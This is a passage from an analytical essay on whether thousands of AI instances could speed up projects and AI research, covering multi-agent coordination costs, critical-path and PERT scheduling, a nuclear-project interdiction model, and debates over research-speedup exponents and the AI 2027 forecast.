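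Because the budgets were equal, each member of a team had less computation than a single agent did. Kim and colleagues conclude that this leaves too little for each agent once a team has more than three or four members, but someone who could run thousands of instances would not have to divide a fixed budget. Equal budgets may also have affected their finding that teams tended to lower the success rate wherever a single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Stronger models exceed that threshold on more tasks, which weakens the case for using teams to raise success rates, but a team might still finish those tasks sooner.

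### Rebuilding context and reconciling results

Part of the coordination cost comes from the way people set up their agents. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, separate two costs that a single agent avoids. Re-exploration cost is the effort each worker spends rediscovering what the coordinating agent already knows, such as earlier decisions about the design. Alignment cost is the effort of reconciling finished pieces that don't fit together, perhaps because two workers chose different names for the same thing. Dividing a set of independent subtasks among workers saves time only if

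sum of all subtask times > longest subtask time + re-exploration cost + alignment cost

SquidAgent is designed to reduce both costs. Each worker starts with a copy of the coordinating agent's whole conversation, so it has little to rediscover. Before the workers start, the coordinating agent writes down shared rules on names, formats and notation. It then estimates the costs and decides, for each stage of the project, whether to divide the work. It estimates in tokens because the model predicted the length of its output much better than the time it would take. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for length and only 0.16 for time.

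Suppose a stage has four subtasks of 5,000 tokens each, and the shared rules take 3,000 tokens to write. A single agent would write 20,000 tokens in sequence. A team would write the rules first and then all four subtasks in parallel, which takes as long as writing 8,000 tokens, so it would be 2.5 times as fast. If the subtasks depend on each other so much that the rules take 6,000 tokens, the speedup falls to 1.8. SquidAgent would then give the stage to a single agent, because it divides the work only when the predicted speedup is above 1.9, to allow for bad estimates.

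SquidAgent took an average of 483 seconds per project on nine writing and programming projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took 1,232 seconds with the same model and no instructions about organising a team, so SquidAgent was about 2.6 times as fast. The two scored about the same for quality. Some rival team systems finished sooner but delivered far less. The quickest averaged 229 seconds and wrote less than a quarter as many words as SquidAgent.

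Lin and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time on four of the projects to see how much each part contributed. Output per second fell by 28 percent when workers no longer inherited the conversation, by 24 percent without the shared rules, and by 32 percent when the system divided every stage it could. In one project, a mathematics textbook, six agents wrote the chapters at the same time, but the four appendices had to cite exact theorem numbers and notation from all the chapters, and the project went faster when a single agent wrote all four appendices.

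These results show that better organisation can remove much of the coordination overhead, but not how much remains. Lin and colleagues set the re-exploration term in their formula to roughly zero without measuring what was left. Inheriting a conversation also slows each worker's writing, because the worker then carries a long record. Lin and colleagues designed the nine projects themselves. On three smaller tasks from an earlier paper, which two of them co-wrote, the speedup over Claude Code was 1.48.

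### From nine agents to thousands

The largest stated team size in these experiments was nine agents. Kim and colleagues varied the team size for two Gemini models and found that the weaker one did best with seven agents, while the stronger one gained little beyond five. Fitting a curve to results like these can't reliably predict the speedup for 1,000 agents, because small teams can reveal a large coordination cost but can't rule out a small one that would dominate in a large team. In the 100-hour task, raising κ from zero to 0.0001 changes the speedup with five workers by less than 0.2 percent, which no experiment with a handful of noisy runs could detect. With 1,000 workers, the same change reduces the speedup from 9.9 to 5.0.

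A large team could also be organized differently from a small one. The term κN(N − 1) describes a team in which every worker has to keep up with every other. If workers report only to a coordinator, the number of channels grows in proportion to the team's size, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck. Reading 1,000 reports at 36 seconds each would take one coordinator ten hours. With three levels of coordinators, each reading ten reports, the information reaches the top after 18 minutes of reading. However, each level passes on only a summary, which may leave out a conflict between workers in distant parts of the hierarchy. None of the three studies tested such a hierarchy. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during a cyber incident in July 2026, so groups of this size exist, but there is no single-agent run of that incident to compare it with.

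Some goals also need very little coordination. If a thousand agents each try a separate approach and any one success is enough, they have no work to merge, so the slowdown in the coding experiments is weak evidence about them. They may still face diminishing returns, such as Trammell's proposed ceiling on useful parallel research, which would apply even if coordination took no time or effort.

The preset dependencies limit what the coding experiments show about real projects, because they both helped and constrained the agents. The researchers had already divided each job into twenty functions, specified each one and listed which functions depended on which others. In a real project someone has to do that work, often without knowing all the dependencies until two pieces fail to fit, so the measured teams had an easier time than most. But the instructions also forbade the agents from dividing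 the job differently, so they could not shorten the chain of sixteen functions. A team working towards a real goal could look for a method with a shorter chain.

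## Finding the minimum duration of a project

The researchers knew the length of the chain of dependent functions in the coding experiments because they had set it. Most projects contain many chains that split, run in parallel and meet again, and it is often unclear which one determines the completion time. Engineers identify that chain with the critical-path method. If they use the shortest time each task could take, the method also gives the project's minimum duration, which is how long it would take even with unlimited workers.

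James Kelley, of the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, and Morgan Walker, of the chemical company DuPont, developed the method in 1957 to schedule construction work. Kelley and Walker (1959) described it in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. They called the longest chain of tasks the "main chain". Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that the name "critical path" came from a team working for the US Navy.

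### The forward and backward passes

The method starts from a list of tasks, with each task's duration and the other tasks that must finish before it can start. For example, a team is building a machine. Design takes 4 weeks. The team then spends 12 weeks writing the control software, while a supplier takes 8 weeks to make and deliver a part based on the design. Integration requires both the software and the part, and takes 2 weeks. The machine then runs for 6 weeks in an endurance test. The delivery counts as a task, even though nobody on the team works on it.

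The forward pass goes through the tasks from first to last and finds the earliest time at which each can start and finish:

earliest start = the latest of the earliest finishes of the tasks it depends on

earliest finish = earliest start + duration

Design finishes in week 4, the part arrives in week 12 and the software is ready in week 16. Integration needs both the part and the software, so it starts in week 16 and ends in week 18. The test then ends in week 24.

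The backward pass starts from week 24 and finds how late each task could finish and start without delaying the project:

latest finish = the earliest of the latest starts of the tasks that depend on it

latest start = latest finish − duration

The slack of a task, which Kelley and Walker call float, is its latest start minus its earliest start.

| Task | Duration (weeks) | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack |
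|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Software | 12 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Wait for the part | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Integration | 2 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 0 |
| Endurance test | 6 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 24 | 0 |

The tasks without slack form the critical path. If any of them takes a week longer, so does the project. But the part can arrive up to four weeks late without delaying the project.

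### Adding workers and recomputing

Shortening a task can change the critical path. Suppose the team gets ten times as many programmers and the work divides perfectly, so the software takes 1.2 weeks instead of 12. Amdahl's formula, which treats all the tasks as sequential, would predict that the project takes 13.2 weeks. But the part still arrives in week 12, so the project takes 20 weeks. The wait for the part is now on the critical path, and the software has 6.8 weeks of slack. The team could have finished just as soon with 1.5 times the programmers, because writing the software in less than 8 weeks doesn't shorten the project.

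Even if unlimited labour cut the design, software and integration to almost no time, the part and the test would still take 14 weeks.

| Labour | Completion time (weeks) | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 24 | design, software, integration, test |
| Ten times the labour on software | 20 | design, part, integration, test |
| Unlimited labour on design, software and integration | 14 | part, test |

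Even 14 weeks is optimistic, since a chain of reasoning takes time however many people or AI instances are available. Kelley and Walker gave every task a "crash duration", a lower limit that extra spending can't reduce. They mention a job that could use ten men but has working space for only five. If the design takes at least one week, the software two and the integration half a week, the minimum duration of the project is 15.5 weeks. The software adds nothing to this total because it can be written during the 14-week wait for the part.

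With the simpler figure of 14 weeks, unlimited labour makes the original team 24/14, or 1.7, times as fast. A single worker who does everything in turn, and orders the part only after finishing the software, needs 32 weeks. Measured against that worker, the speedup from unlimited labour is 32/14, or 2.3, and the serial fraction is 44 percent instead of 58. Yet the worker could get back to 24 weeks without any help by ordering the part as soon as the design is ready. The speedup and the serial fraction both depend on how well the original project was organised, but the 14 weeks do not. The minimum duration is therefore the figure to use for estimating how soon a project could be finished.

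### What DuPont learned from it

Kelley and Walker first tried the method on a real project, the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which they divided into 393 jobs and 156 deliveries. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. The calculation identified seven critical deliveries, three of which were not on the list that DuPont's regular schedulers had already drawn up. It also indicated that the plant could be ready two months sooner at no extra cost, and another two months sooner for 1 percent more in direct costs, because DuPont would have to hurry only the critical jobs.

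Those savings were calculated, but DuPont also tested the method in practice at a chemical plant in Louisville. Parts of the plant had to be shut down regularly for maintenance, and the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93 after the planners adopted the method. Kelley and Walker attribute this mainly to better analysis, and they expected faster work on the critical jobs to reduce the average to 78 hours. They were reporting on their own invention and had no comparison group. Still, a reduction of a quarter shows that a project's usual completion time can be well above its minimum, even when experienced engineers do the work.

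The basic method assumes there are enough workers for every task that is ready to start. In one case, a schedule required 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent. More than tripling the number of mechanics would therefore have shortened that project by only about a sixth.

Experts who assess AI risk could make the same mistake as DuPont's schedulers, who knew their work well but still missed three of seven critical deliveries. An expert may be sure that a certain delivery or experiment will hold up a dangerous project, but that opinion is more reliable if someone has listed the other tasks and worked out the slack.

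### Uncertain durations

Nobody knows in advance exactly how long a task will take. In 1958 the US Navy was managing about 3,000 contractors and agencies on the Polaris missile, and it set up the team that devised the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. Planners who use PERT ask for three estimates of each task's duration: optimistic (o), most likely (m) and pessimistic (p). The usual formula for the expected duration is

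(o + 4m + p)/6

If the programmers estimate 8, 12 and 22 weeks, the expected duration is 13 weeks. PERT then uses each task's expected duration in the forward and backward passes.

PERT underestimates the average duration where paths merge, because the next task has to wait for whichever path finishes last. Suppose the team has enough programmers that writing the software takes 8 weeks on average, the same as waiting for the part, and that each is equally likely to take 6 weeks or 10. PERT uses 8 weeks for both and estimates 20 weeks for the project. But at least one of them takes 10 weeks in three cases out of four, so integration starts on average 9 weeks after the design is finished, and the project takes 21 weeks on average. Kelley and Walker pointed out this bias in 1959. Ballesteros-Pérez writes in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*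 that the original PERT significantly underestimated average durations because it neglected merging. In an example from *Project schedule risk analysis*, three merging paths took 24 days on average, while PERT estimated 21 and the basic critical-path method estimated 17.

The bias gets worse as more paths merge. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of two paths that each have a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36 percent, which falls to 22 percent with a third such path. It also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading directly into it. If each task had a 95 percent chance of being on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have about a 5 percent chance of being on time. Delays with a common cause, such as a strike, would make the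 bias smaller.

So a simple estimate is usually too short for one team. But if many teams attempt the same project, the fastest one may matter more than the average. In the machine example, each team has a one in four chance that the software and the part both take 6 weeks, which lets it finish the project in 18 weeks. With ten independent teams, the chance that at least one finishes that fast is 94 percent.

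### Failed tests, quicker routes and forgotten tasks

A critical-path diagram has no loops, since every task must be complete before the next one begins, but when a real machine fails a test, engineers repair it and test it again. Suppose the machine passes its endurance test half the time, and each failure means 2 weeks of repairs and another 6-week test. It fails once on average, which raises the original team's average time from 24 weeks to 32. Even if unlimited labour made repairs instant, the repeated tests would raise the project's average duration from 14 weeks to 20.

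A thousand AI instances that cannot make a test run faster may still reduce the number of rounds. They might check the design more carefully, so that it passes more often, or build three different versions and test them together. If each version has an independent one in two chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in the first round is seven in eight. Each version needs its own part and test stand, so this takes more than labour. A team that makes fewer mistakes may need fewer rounds than past projects did, so records of those projects can overstate its minimum duration.

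A different method can shorten the project much more. Kelley gives the example of builders who choose quick-setting concrete instead of the ordinary kind. The minimum duration of a project is really

the shortest, over all possible routes, of the longest chain on each route

If the engineers find a design that uses a part they already have, the minimum time to build the machine falls from 14 weeks to 6. A planner can calculate the longest chain of dependent steps for every known route, but there may be a faster route that nobody has thought of.

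Bought-in components raise a similar problem. The 8-week wait for the part might consist of one week of machining and seven in the supplier's queue. The team couldn't shorten that wait with its own labour, but it could pay for priority and get the part in a week, which would reduce the minimum duration to 7 weeks. The wait depends on the supplier's other orders, and it could lengthen if the supplier loses a machine or refuses to sell.

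Planners also leave tasks out. If a safety inspector needs three weeks to approve the finished machine before the test can begin, the minimum duration is 17 weeks, not 14. Even a careful plan can change a lot. During the chemical plant project, DuPont decided to do most of the subcontracted work itself. That decision and design changes altered about 40 percent of the plan. A management review of the Coast Guard schedule identified only one risk when 3,920 activities remained, which GAO thought improbable.

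Project managers worry most about merging paths, failed tests and forgotten tasks, because these make projects take longer than planned. In a safety case that relies on a minimum duration, quicker routes and faster deliveries matter more, because they could make the real minimum shorter than the estimate.

### A project to build a nuclear weapon

Harney, Brown and colleagues, based mainly at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, applied the method to nuclear weapons in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (2006). They modelled the industrial project a state would carry out to produce a first, small batch. They estimated the time, labour, energy and money each task would take at normal and expedited speeds, and then the earliest possible completion time at two levels of resources.

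A later study used this model to find out how other countries could delay such a project. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project*, had already described the general form of the problem, which is a game with two players. An interdictor, such as a group of states, moves first and chooses some tasks to delay. It might do so with an embargo, for example, but its budget covers only a few tasks. The project's planner sees the choice and replies with the fastest remaining plan, by spending more on other tasks or changing to another route. No amount of spending can push a task below its lower limit. The interdictor therefore looks for

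the maximum, over all affordable sets of delays, of the minimum, over all plans, of the completion time

Delaying a task that is not on the critical path can lengthen a project more than delaying one that is. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example in which an interdictor can delay either any critical task by two weeks or a task with two weeks of slack by six weeks. The first option lengthens the project by two weeks and the second by four, because two of the six weeks only use up the slack.

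In their model, the nuclear project took 260 weeks, or five years, if nobody interfered and the planner had unlimited resources. Delaying two well-chosen tasks raised that to 348 weeks.

| Delayed tasks | Completion time (weeks) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | |
| One | 312–316 | 20–22% |
| Two, and the planner adapts | 348 | 34% |
| Two, and the planner does not notice | 356 | 37% |
| Four | 368 | 42% |

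The figures for one and four delayed tasks come from runs in which the planner had a limited budget and adapted to the delays. One delay added at least 52 weeks, about half as much as four did. Secrecy added little time. A planner who knew about both delays and reorganised the whole project recovered only 8 of the 96 weeks.

This last result bears on what an AI system could add as a planner. The planner in the model already chooses the best possible reply from the available options, so a more capable planner could improve on it only by finding a route that the model leaves out or a way to do some task in less than its supposed minimum time.

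Brown and colleagues calculated the totals for an imaginary country, a medium-sized developing state with nuclear power stations, good universities and its own uranium ore. They also assumed how long each interdiction would delay a task, and called these assumptions modest. Their model used fixed durations, which leave out the bias where paths merge. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, later treated the durations as uncertain and let the interdictor either commit to a plan at the start or adapt it as the project went on. An interdictor who can adapt never has to do worse on average, because they can still follow the original plan.

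Even so, the 260-week figure helps show what thousands of AI instances might change, since "unlimited resources" in the model is close to unlimited workers. On those assumptions, a larger workforce would not shorten the project to less than five years, which would give inspectors many chances to notice it. But Harney and colleagues estimated the lower limits for a project staffed by people. The total does not show how much of the critical path is design and analysis, which AI might do faster, and how much is construction or waiting. Estimating AI's effect would require setting a new lower limit for every task and then recalculating the critical path.

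The model also assumes that the planner knows which routes will work. The leaders of the Manhattan Project were unsure which way of producing material for the atomic bomb would succeed on an industrial scale, so they paid for several routes at the same time. This did not make any single route faster, but it meant that they would not have to start again if one failed. This approach requires building several sets of plants, and AI instances that help design them do not remove the cost of construction.

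## How much extra researchers speed up AI research

Planners can list the tasks in a nuclear weapons project because several countries have carried one out, but nobody can do this for AI research, where each result suggests experiments that no one had thought of before. Economists who model research therefore leave out the individual tasks and the critical path. They use a single exponent to represent everything that keeps a large group from being proportionally faster than a small one.

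The size of that exponent matters because AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. If thousands of automated researchers greatly speed up the field, more capable models arrive sooner and then do better research themselves, which leaves people less time to find out whether the models are safe.

### Researchers to the power lambda

The usual model is

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

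where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. A positive β means that each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. It appears as a "potential parallelization penalty" in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls it the stepping-on-toes parameter, because people who do research side by side partly repeat each other's work.

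With N times as many researchers, progress is N^λ times as fast. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, whatever the size of the workforce, so the time to reach any given level of technology falls by the same factor. A thousand times as many researchers would make a year's progress in 23 days if λ is 0.4, and in three days if it is 0.7.

| Increase in researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
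|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup, λ = 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 251 |
| Speedup, λ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 | 15,849 |
| Speedup, λ = 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Amdahl's law, 5 percent serial | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |

In the last row, the present workforce counts as a single worker. This version of Amdahl's law gives a larger speedup than the power law with λ = 0.4 until the workforce has grown about 1,700-fold. Beyond that, the power law gives the larger speedup, because it keeps rising while Amdahl's formula has almost reached its ceiling.

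### Where the values come from

Most of the values of λ in this debate are assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the economy as a whole, with the warning that λ is hard to separate from β. The formula for steady growth shows why:

growth of technology = λ × growth in researchers / β

With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year. The rate is the same with λ = 1 and β = 3.2, or with λ = 0.4 and β = 1.28, so we can't tell from records of steady growth which pair is right. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold, the three pairs would give speedups of 178, 1,000 and 16, respectively. We can't test this directly against history because no economy has had a similar jump.

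Tadepalli runs into the same obstacle with data on AI, but he can work around it because he asks a different question, which is whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. One requirement is that each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles the amount of AI research the same chips can do. He estimates that it produces 1.07 doublings, which is barely enough, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. That figure depends on the ratio of λ to β, so it could be the same whether λ is 0.4 or 1, and it doesn't show how much a thousand extra instances would speed up a company.

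The values people use for AI companies are based on even less evidence. In a 2025 thought experiment, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, chose exponents equivalent to 0.7 for a company workforce that grows from 800 to 4,000 and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000, in order to make a comparison fair. In the discussion that followed, someone used 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of. They believed it came from studies of software engineering but named none. None of these figures comes from an experiment with AI agents.

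The penalty may not be constant either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could do the most divisible work first, leaving work that is harder to share. Greenblatt's drop from 0.7 to 0.3 has the same effect.

The standard model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, which is a reason to be wary of any calculation that multiplies the number of AI instances without accounting for how good each one is.

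### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is 0.7, about 5.5 million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell thinks results like this show that the power law must fail at some point, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, extra staff can't remove the wait.

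Trammell concludes that at any moment a field can use only so much research effort. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing, carrying out, coordinating and combining the work. Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is one example. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort these tools can absorb. If they can absorb 50 times the present effort and λ is 0.7, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 15 times faster, compared with 126 times faster without the limit.

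The limit can rise because research also produces better tools. What happens after AI takes over research therefore depends on how quickly the limit rises.

| How quickly the limit rises | Progress after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Accelerates as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology, but more slowly than research effort | Still accelerates, but less quickly |
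| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | May grow faster than before, but does not keep accelerating |

This weakens the usual argument for expecting an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In the standard model, an explosion follows if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs grew. In Trammell's model, that condition is necessary but not sufficient. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of using them, so past growth gives little idea of what happens when researchers become plentiful. The past data may also be too favourable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that they come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress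 analysts attribute to research may be due to the extra chips.

Trammell doesn't estimate the limit for AI research, or claim that it will prevent or even delay an explosion. He also gives reasons why AI researchers might have a higher limit than people. Instances start with the same knowledge, can easily share code and experiment logs, and presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Copies of one model are now too alike, but developers might eventually use fine-tuning and continual learning to make them more varied than a human team. He expects switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number who can usefully work together.

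That seems plausible, though the self-organising coding teams overwrote each other's files despite identical starting points. Some of the jump will have to come from better ways of organising agents.

### Newman and AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress with supporting forecasts. To predict the time from one milestone to the next, the forecast divides the time people would need without AI by an estimate of how much AI would speed up the work. The blogger Newman responded the same month with *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

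| From | To | Years without AI help | Speedup at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task | 95 | 250 |

The speedup is 2,000 at the final milestone. These steps add up to 117 years, but dividing each by the speedup at its start reduces the total to 1.8 years.

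Newman objected that speedups this large are possible only if almost every part of the work accelerates. By Amdahl's law, research can go 2,000 times as fast only if at most 0.05 percent of the work stays at its old pace, or about one hour in a working year. Besides running experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Newman imagined 200 such activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the workload. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but little help with the other ten, at least 1 percent of the work does not get faster, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

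However, a limit of 100 would barely change the forecast, raising it from 1.8 years to 2.4 by the same crude division. A limit of 10 would raise it to about 12 years, so Newman's objection matters much more if roughly a tenth of the work is hard to speed up.

The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They noted that AI can speed up progress by choosing better experiments, even without saving time. If researchers learn three times as much from the experiments an AI chooses, progress triples. This holds even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, a case where Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to two. Newman accepted that better choices can make up for some slow work, but not all of it. For example, he doubted that progress in other areas would quickly make a model better at subjective tasks if nobody has a good way to judge its answers.

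Tadepalli's model shows how much depends on this disagreement. In his model, σ measures how well extra output on some research tasks makes up for a shortage on others. Write h for the share of tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour on the remaining tasks, total research effort can be no more than

h^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could achieve alone. When σ is 0, there is no compensation and the limit is 1/h, which is Amdahl's limit with h as the serial fraction. If people still have to do 1 percent of the tasks, that gives Newman's figure of 100. With σ = 0.5 the limit is 10,000, and with Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 it is about 134,000, although λ would make the resulting speedup smaller. Tadepalli allows σ to be anywhere from 0 to 0.83. That range is wide enough for both sides to keep their positions.

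In the comments, Greenblatt instead read each milestone as a claim about the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher can do the job of the best human researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, so it must already be good at whatever would otherwise hold up the work. On that reading, Newman's ten activities would no longer be bottlenecks when the milestone arrives.

Greenblatt also pointed out that the copies would be fast as well as numerous. Suppose that an AI is only as good as a person at the ten activities, and that extra workers don't help with them. Copies that work 30 times as fast would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman replied that speed and numbers don't help where an AI isn't competent, and gave the example of many very fast researchers who choose their experiments badly. Greenblatt answered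 that an AI like that would not have reached the milestone.

Newman conceded in the comments that his argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each one. But he still found the largest speedups hard to believe, and noted that broader milestones might take longer to reach. His remaining doubts were about how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speedups were possible without much more compute, data and human expertise. Greenblatt also thought the forecast's speedups were too high, and that its estimates of how long unaided people would take were somewhat too long.

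Newman was right to concede, but the definitions only determine what happens after a milestone is reached. A company whose models can do most research tasks but lack one essential skill hasn't reached the milestone. Its progress still depends on how much of the work requires that skill and how well the company can compensate.

### Slow corporations

The exchange led to a broader argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post mainly by Greenblatt, with Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, as co-author. The post compares three imaginary companies that each use the same total compute, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year.

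| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | typical mix after rapid hiring | like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which would make its progress at least ten times as fast. He expects the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp to bring a similar or larger speedup, and his best guess is a factor of 20.

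By this argument, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping. Greenblatt imagines aliens who work 50 times as slowly as people but have similar amounts of compute. They could also ask how much automating their research would help, and for them the step would look much like the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

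The exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 come from this comparison. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. With those exponents, each difference in staff changes effective labour by a factor of about three. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed, which has no parallelization penalty. Its speed and numbers together give it about 160 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before counting ability. Greenblatt's guess of 20 is much lower, which allows for the fixed supply of compute to slow the company considerably.

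One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, while NormalCorp has 2,500. Real companies have built their methods around their own mix of labour and compute. A SlowCorp that had developed with few people and many chips would work differently. For example, it would have automated far more of its experiments and split its largest training runs so that they finished in a day. Part of its failure in the story therefore comes from being placed in a world whose methods suit a different mix, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching benefit.

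Greenblatt had considered a similar problem, in which a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water grows hardly any more. He doubted that this asymmetry made a big difference, because the compute used in AI research had already grown more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years. The commenter replied that researchers had time to adapt as compute grew.

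The commenter's objection is a strong one, because nobody has reliable intuitions about SlowCorp, and nobody has measured Greenblatt's factor of 20 either.

Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that much faster and better researchers would achieve almost nothing extra, though it gives little reason to think the factor is 20 rather than 5.

Another commenter suspected that the underlying disagreement was about how much of research has to happen in sequence. Suppose a field needs 100 discoveries that take a month each. If the longest chain of dependent discoveries has 50 links, unlimited researchers cut the total from 100 months to 50. If the longest chain has only five, they cut it to five months. So people who picture research as having shorter chains will expect more from extra researchers. But researchers who work 50 times as fast would finish even the chain of 50 in a month,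 apart from any time spent waiting for experiments.

### Experiments that could separate the views

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period helps separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

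The competing models predict different results for such a test. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 should make progress 25 times faster if λ is 0.7, and about six times faster if it is 0.4. If λ is 0.7 but the group can use only 50 agents, progress should be about three times faster. Researchers would need to test several group sizes in between, because a ceiling and a low λ can produce the same two measurements.

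They could also compare 100 instances at standard speed with ten instances at ten times the speed, which is now feasible for some models on the fastest inference services. Both groups do the same total amount of thinking. As long as experiments don't hold them up, the smaller group should progress twice as fast if λ is 0.7 and four times as fast if it is 0.4.

In the paper behind his proposal, Trammell suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT as another source of evidence. If the improvements work independently of each other, researchers could have found them at the same time. But if many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

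*AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested parallel AI researchers on tasks that included speeding up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that had specialised roles and shared their findings produced kernels that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those from agents that explored independently. In all seven comparisons, they also did better than agents that shared findings but had no specialised roles. Coordination can therefore improve a group's results, but these figures don't show how progress changes as the group grows.

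In the dispute over *AI 2027*, Newman wanted a full list of the activities involved in building new models, with the speedup AI gives to each. Anthropic's research and development on models has since been sorted into 378 categories, which were weighted by staff time and rated on how far AI has automated each one (Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright, 2026). Only the totals were published, so outsiders can't see which activities lag or whether the same ones do so year after year.

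Researchers have also begun to measure whether choosing better experiments can make up for slow ones. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how much an AI researcher's decisions improve what it achieves with a given amount of compute. Claude Opus 5 did better when it used more tokens to reason. In the most demanding setting, it had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient in this setting as in its ordinary maximum setting, at 53 percent more total cost. The gain equals about 1.4 months of recent progress in AI models, but the 95 percent range for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may not have helped.

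## Waiting for experiments in AI research

In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5 could think about its next experiment while the current one ran, but it still had to wait for the result. Researchers at AI companies wait first for a share of the company's compute, and then for the experiment or training run to finish. Extra chips can remove the first wait but only partly shorten the second.

### Queues and training runs

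Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and 40 experiments ready to run, each needing 100 chips for a day. Ten can run at once, so all 40 take four days. With 2,000 chips they take two days, and with 4,000 they take one. Extra researchers only add to the queue. Like the backlog of code reviews at Anthropic, this queue comes from a shortage, and the company can end it by buying more chips.

With more than 4,000 chips there is no queue, but each experiment still takes a day unless the company spreads it over more chips. That works up to a point. Training a model means making a long series of small updates to its weights, and each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. The duration of a run is therefore

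number of updates × time per update

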